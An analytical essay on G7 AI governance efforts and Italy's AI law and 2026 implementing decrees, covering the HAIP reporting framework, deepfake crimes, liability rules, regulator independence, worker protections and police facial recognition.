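In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many questions asked whether a company did something but not how, so answers about privacy, for example, often showed little more than that a policy existed. Most companies did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They also rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether their safety tests worked. Some leading developers relied heavily on links to their own policy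 documents and were vague about how those policies worked in practice.

A second version, launched on 28 May 2026, fixes some of this. It has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers AI agents. It should make reports easier to compare, but the OECD still does not verify them.

### The AI Hub

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development was only a proposal at the March 2024 ministerial. CEPA wrote that Italy set it up in April with the UN, the African Union and African governments. Italy probably announced the Hub then rather than opening it, since in June the G7 leaders welcomed Italy's "decision to establish" it with the UN Development Programme. The Hub opened in Rome in June 2025.

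Its job is to bring governments, companies and development bodies together to build AI skills and local AI industries in developing countries, especially in Africa. CEPA connects this to Meloni's wider Africa policy, which aims to use Italian investment to reduce illegal migration and secure energy supplies.

Neither the ministers' declaration nor the Apulia communiqué gave the Hub a budget, a target or a deadline, and the Toronto compliance report did not score it, so it is hard to say whether the Hub is doing well. The G7 promised little beyond creating it, which Italy did. Creating the Hub was easier than delivering common rules, since Italy and the UN could go ahead without getting the other six governments to change anything.

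### Kananaskis and Evian

Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, kept the work on jobs but put more emphasis on AI adoption. At the Kananaskis summit that June, the leaders gave priority to adoption, especially by small firms, along with infrastructure and help for workers changing jobs, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026). Italy had also emphasised small firms. In December the G7 labour ministers followed up the Cagliari plan with the *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* (G7, 2025), whose examples are useful to ministries that already want to act but put no pressure on the others.

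By the Evian summit in June 2026, the main issue was access to the best models. On 12 June, three days before the summit began, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this made the other members more worried about depending on the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders, a first for the G7. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

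The summit's main economic text, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), reflects little of Meloni's agenda. In its paragraph on AI, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, while considering the effects on productivity and labour markets. They also ask a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The statement doesn't use the term "human-centred" and contains none of the binding standards that Meloni called for at the same summit. It also doesn't meet the bishops' requests before the summit for clear international rules and for leaders to "disarm" AI, which Santucci explains as taking it out of military, economic and cognitive competition.

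The French presidency did keep the reporting system going, and the OECD launched the new version alongside France's digital ministers' meeting.

### Are voluntary commitments worth having?

The best argument for the voluntary reports is that the realistic alternative was probably nothing. The G7 can't make law, and a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the important companies. Under the voluntary system, several of those companies publicly answered the same questions within two years of the Hiroshima summit. Bogen and colleagues also found that the exercise can help companies clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in their procedures. Their customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier.

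Limited evidence suggests that G7 governments keep more of their promises than one might expect. Davies (2024), in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, gives an average compliance score of 85% for digital commitments made between 1975 and 2023. That average covers only 17 of 229 commitments, and it is even weaker evidence if the scoring was as generous as it was for Apulia.

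The main problem with voluntary commitments is that they have the least effect on the companies that most need them. A careful developer loses little by reporting, but a careless one can decline to report or submit something vague that nobody will check. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the reporting system, fewer than half had submitted a report when Bogen and colleagues looked.

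The Code also barely addresses Meloni's biggest worries because, like the Bletchley safety tests, it mostly covers how developers manage their systems' risks. The Cagliari plan does address jobs, but it places even lighter demands on governments than the Code does on companies.

I think the reporting system is worth keeping as a source of information, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to keep AI under control. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy or fund AI, which would be a fairly easy improvement. Italy could try this without waiting for a treaty, and companies that didn't take part could then lose some business.

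## The Italian AI law and the disputes over Meloni's record at home

Meloni told the Senate in June 2026 that her government had done "something more than talk" about AI, Radiocor reported. That is true, since Italy now has a national AI law and two detailed decrees. These follow her warnings fairly closely on deepfakes and compensation for people harmed by AI. They do much less about jobs and give the police powers that are hard to reconcile with her language about human dignity. Her government's first big decision on AI regulation also conflicted with what she has said since.

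### The 2023 position on foundation models

In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the EU's AI Act, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could add them later if companies kept breaking the codes.

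The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. They also worried that untested rules would hold back European developers. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Italy had no developer as prominent as either, so it was probably more concerned about the firms that would use the models. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's Brussels lobby, also warned against heavy rules for foundation models.

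Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament from the opposition Democratic Party (PD), was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators and opposed relying on voluntary codes. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was among the academics who criticised the idea. Their side's best point was that a flaw in a foundation model carries over into every product built on it, and the small companies building those products usually can't inspect or repair the model. Regulating only applications would therefore burden many of the small firms that Italy wanted to help.

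The Parliament won most of this argument. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act keeps codes only as a way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties.

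Meloni warned the United Nations about AI without rules two months before the joint paper, in which her government asked for weaker rules on the models that she thought might replace human intellect. One could partly defend her by saying that she wanted global rules and feared that Europe would restrict itself first. Her call for binding standards at Evian in 2026 is much closer to Benifei's position than to her government's in 2023.

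### What Law 132/2025 does

The Senate passed the law on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. ADVANT Nctm's *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as the first national law in the EU to supplement the AI Act. It has 28 articles and came into force on 10 October 2025. Its main rules for particular fields are:

- Work: employers must tell workers when they use AI and train them to use it.
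- Professions: lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work, which must remain the larger part. They must tell clients in plain language which systems they use.
- Health: AI may help with diagnosis and treatment, but the doctor makes the final decision.
- Courts: judges may use AI for analysis and drafting, but not to decide cases.
- Copyright: a work made with the help of AI can have protection if it results from the author's own intellectual effort.
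- Children: under-14s need a parent's consent to use AI. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves if the information they get is clear.

Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that non-profit researchers working in the public interest can reuse health data without asking patients again, once they have removed direct identifiers. They must notify the Garante, which then has 30 days to block the project. The blog also reports that AI developers may mine texts and data that they have accessed lawfully, unless the owner opts out. The opt-out rule leaves authors to protect themselves, which is a modest result for a government that promises to defend human creativity.

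The rule on children, in article 4 of the law (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), covers "access to artificial intelligence technologies", a phrase wide enough to include much ordinary software. The rule will also be hard to enforce without reliable age checks, the same problem the Garante had with ChatGPT.

Most of the law's additions concern people who use AI, since the AI Act already regulates those who develop it. The law puts no extra safety duties on the developers of foundation models, and Italy had little room to add any. Parliament also dropped two stronger proposals. One would have required public bodies to keep their AI servers in Italy, but the final text only states a preference for Italian data centres when they choose certain suppliers. The other would have required labels on news that AI had generated or altered. Inside Privacy points out that the AI Act's general transparency rules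 still apply, but it is odd that Meloni's majority removed a labelling rule less than a year before she asked the G7 for global ones.

### The deepfake offence

The law adds article 612-quater to the criminal code. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

- The accused passed on, published or otherwise spread images, video or voices that someone had faked or altered with AI.
- The person shown or imitated had not consented.
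- The material could deceive people into thinking it was genuine.
- It caused that person unjust harm.

The penalty is one to five years in prison. The victim normally has to file a complaint, but prosecutors can act without one if the victim cannot protect themselves because of age or illness, if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions, or if the case is connected to another crime they must prosecute anyway.

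These conditions sensibly leave room for obvious satire. But the third also creates a gap, because a clearly labelled pornographic deepfake may humiliate the woman in it without deceiving anyone. A court might then have to rely on defamation, the charge in Meloni's own case. The article also does not criminalise making a deepfake and keeping it private.

The article protects individuals more than it protects elections. A fake announcement that polling stations have closed might mislead thousands of voters without harming anyone it depicts. Another part of the law covers some of these cases. Italy already punished people who use deception to interfere with someone's political rights, and the penalty is now two to six years if they use AI to do it. The law also generally increases penalties when AI makes a crime more insidious or its effects worse. Enforcement depends on finding the culprit,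 which is difficult if they posted from abroad under a false name.

### The decrees of 2026

The law gave the government twelve months to fill in the details. On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees. *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026) presented them as keeping AI under an ethical and humanist vision. Alfredo Mantovano, an undersecretary in Meloni's office, said Italy was the first nation with comprehensive national legislation on AI, according to *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026).

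Both decrees are now in force. The one on policing and liability went to parliament on 24 June, as Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) records. The cabinet gave it final approval on 4 August, and it took effect on 30 September as Legislative Decree 160/2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The one on the supervisory authorities, training and work is dated 7 October, three days before the government's deadline, and took effect on 23 October as Decree 179/2026, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026).

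The liability rules in Decree 160 may be the most useful thing the government has done on AI. Someone harmed by an AI system can ask a judge to order access to its technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If there was a breach of the rules, the court presumes that it caused the harm. The victim can sue close to home and claim directly from the insurer. These provisions help because an ordinary person has little chance of proving what went wrong inside an AI system. Legal 500 traces the presumption and the access to documents to the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal that the Commission has withdrawn.

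Decree 160 also makes it a crime to endanger life or safety by failing to take the required safety or human-oversight measures for a high-risk system. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to national security. However, a recent EU amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so there may be few required measures to violate until then.

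### Are AgID and ACN independent enough?

AgID accredits and monitors the bodies that check high-risk systems. ACN inspects the systems themselves and can impose fines. Both agencies answer to the government, and the prime minister appoints ACN's director. The government preferred them to a new authority. That choice has practical advantages because the agencies already had technical staff and a new body would have taken time to set up.

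The European Commission objected to giving this job to government agencies in its 2024 opinion on the draft law. According to ADVANT Nctm, the Commission said that such agencies do not ensure full independence, and the law that parliament passed did not resolve the point. The Garante had asked for the job in March 2024, partly because it is independent, and the opposition also wanted an independent authority.

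The government then made a partial concession. Under Decree 179, the Garante oversees high-risk AI in biometrics, emotion recognition and justice, as Studio Cataldi explains. These are among the areas where the AI Act requires the same independence as data protection law does. The Bank of Italy, Consob (the stock market regulator) and Ivass (the insurance regulator) supervise systems in their own sectors. The Garante also reviewed the draft in July, before the cabinet adopted it (Garante Privacy, 2026).

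This probably resolves most of the legal objection, but not the political one. If a ministry used a faulty system to decide whose benefits to stop, ACN, an agency under the prime minister, would have to investigate another part of her government. It may well do so properly, but it has had its full powers for only six weeks and has no track record.

*Il Sole 24 Ore*, the business daily owned by the employers' federation Confindustria, warns in *Hi-tech rules* that the responsibilities of ACN and the sector regulators may overlap. The June draft sent conflicts to a committee in the prime minister's office and a working group at the industry ministry, according to the newspaper's *Legislative decrees*. Companies have good reason to care, since a dispute over jurisdiction undid the Garante's ChatGPT fine.

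### One billion euros and the "Italian way"

The law allows the state to invest up to €1 billion in Italian companies, in exchange for shares, through the venture capital arm of Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. Meloni promised this money in March 2024. AI has to share it with cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications. The rest of the law must be carried out without extra public spending, except for €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for the foreign ministry to try out AI in its services.

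Opposition politicians have criticised the law for its lack of new money. The government can reply that Italy has one of the highest public debts in Europe and has to attract outside investment. The government has had some success with this. In October 2024 Microsoft promised €4.3 billion over two years for cloud and AI infrastructure in Italy, and in February 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged to invest $40 billion across several sectors, including data centres.

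These sums are far larger than the state's own fund, but they pay for foreign data centres, which give Italian companies computing power nearby but no say over the models that run there. The centres also employ few people once they are built. A local data centre is little help if a developer has to withdraw its model, as happened in June 2026 when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

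Italy's national AI strategy for 2024–2026 covered research, public administration, business and training. Its priorities were reasonable, but the committee updating it started work only half a year before it ran out.

Meloni's answer to the shortage of money is to build on Italy's strengths. In her October speech to Assolombarda, she presented manufacturing as the country's opportunity in AI. The idea is plausible because Italy is the EU's second-largest manufacturer, and its machinery makers, for example, have data and know-how that an American laboratory lacks. They could profit from using AI well even if nobody in Italy builds a frontier model.

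Many of these firms are small, and small companies are still far behind large ones in using AI. Istat, the national statistics office, found that 16.4% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 20% across the EU. The Italian figure was double that of 2024, so Italian firms are catching up quickly. The "Italian way" looks credible as a plan for using AI, but it would not make Italy less dependent on foreign models, and higher factory profits would do little for the office workers and professionals Meloni worries about most.

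### Does the law protect workers?

The government says that it does, and can point to the duties to inform and train staff, the observatory on AI and work, and the rule that human effort must prevail in the professions. ADVANT Nctm also interprets the law as banning automated performance assessments that workers cannot contest. But the article on work is more general. It requires AI to be safe, reliable and transparent, and to respect dignity, so workers might need a court to confirm the ban.

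The duty to inform is weaker than it looks, because the law ties it to an older rule that Meloni's government had already narrowed. From 2022, employers had to tell staff about automated systems used to hire, manage or monitor them. A government decree of May 2023 limited this to "fully" automated systems and exempted those covered by trade secrets. An employer could therefore argue that the duty doesn't apply if a manager signs off on the software's recommendations, which is probably how most AI at work operates.

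The G7's Cagliari action plan went further than Law 132, at least on paper, because it also supported consulting workers. The law creates no new right for them to be consulted or to bargain over the introduction of AI. According to Studio Cataldi, Decree 179 has since added some protections in labour law. These could close part of the gap if they also cover decisions that a person formally approves.

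None of these rules deals with Meloni's main fear, that AI will take people's work. An employer can inform and train its staff and respect their dignity, and still replace half of them with AI. The rule on professions comes closest, since it stops a law firm from selling advice that is mostly the work of a machine. But it contains no penalty of its own, and it would not stop the firm from doing the same work with fewer junior lawyers. The evidence on jobs is still too thin to say that Italy needs stronger measures now, but it will need them if Meloni is right about what is coming.

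### Facial recognition and public order

The AI Act bans the police from identifying people in public by their faces in real time, with three exceptions: searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in a list of serious crimes. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own rules. Italy did this in Decree 160, so the decree does not in itself depart from European law.

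The dispute was mainly about biometric surveillance of crowds. According to Barbera (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale con l'IA, il governo accelera ma Pd e M5S insorgono*, the July draft would have let the police keep for seven days the biometric data of people who passed cameras in sensitive places, such as squares, stadiums and marches. The police could have used the data if a crime took place in that time and would otherwise have had to delete it. The draft followed violence in Bologna and clashes with opponents of a high-speed railway. The PD and the Five Star Movement asked a Senate committee for more time. When the majority refused, the two parties walked out and complained of an ambush.

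They objected that the police would collect data on people who were not suspected of anything. A memorandum to the Camera dei Deputati (2026) described biometric identification as the most problematic part of the draft and called for a ban on universities and companies building police data into AI models for other uses. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, an essay for a left-wing research centre in Rome, argued that exceptions, ambiguous wording and weak controls could make the European guarantees meaningless. A European spokesperson then said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was prohibited, according to Domani's *No alle schedature di Stato*, and even Forza Italia, Meloni's coalition partner, asked for limits.

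Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, promised in June that there would be no "Big Brother". The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, insisted that "the machine decides nothing" because a prosecutor or judge must always be involved. The final text supports their claims more than the July draft did. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that cameras may still record crowds, but the police may not process the faces before a crime. They can run facial recognition only afterwards, and only to confirm the identity of an existing suspect. The system deletes the images after seven days.

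One provision lets the police link images of faces to the identity details on people's tickets at some places and events, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*. In a stadium, this would produce a temporary list of who was there and what they looked like, and nearly all of them would be innocent. Even in seven days, someone could copy the data. Domani's *«Nessun Grande fratello» Le regole del governo per l'Ia* warned of abuse by police officers and of criminals getting into the databases. These risks are plausible in Italy, where Milan prosecutors in 2024 accused a private investigation firm, Equalize, of illegally obtaining information from police files.

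In October 2026 the government returned to the subject in a public-order package. Enikos' *Σκληραίνει τη στάση της η Μελόνι* (2026), a Greek report, says the package includes AI-assisted biometric recognition to identify demonstrators who cover their faces. It would also let the police detain people, including minors, before a protest on suspicion that they might commit offences, and would send 500 more soldiers to Milan. President Sergio Mattarella did not agree to give the soldiers powers close to those of the police.

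The police have a legitimate reason to identify a masked man who has thrown a petrol bomb, and they could do so after the event under the rules in Decree 160. Identifying him live would be much harder to justify, because rioting and damage to property are not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes. Covered faces also make the software more likely to misidentify innocent people at the same protest.

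Decree 160 is largely "human-centred" if the term means only that a person takes the final decision. But Meloni also uses it to mean that technology should serve people's dignity and freedom, and the cameras may deter someone from joining a lawful march even if a judge reviews every match. At Evian she counted privacy law among the things that separate democracies from authoritarian states. The July draft fit poorly with that argument, and the final decree came closer to it only because of Brussels, the opposition and her coalition partner.
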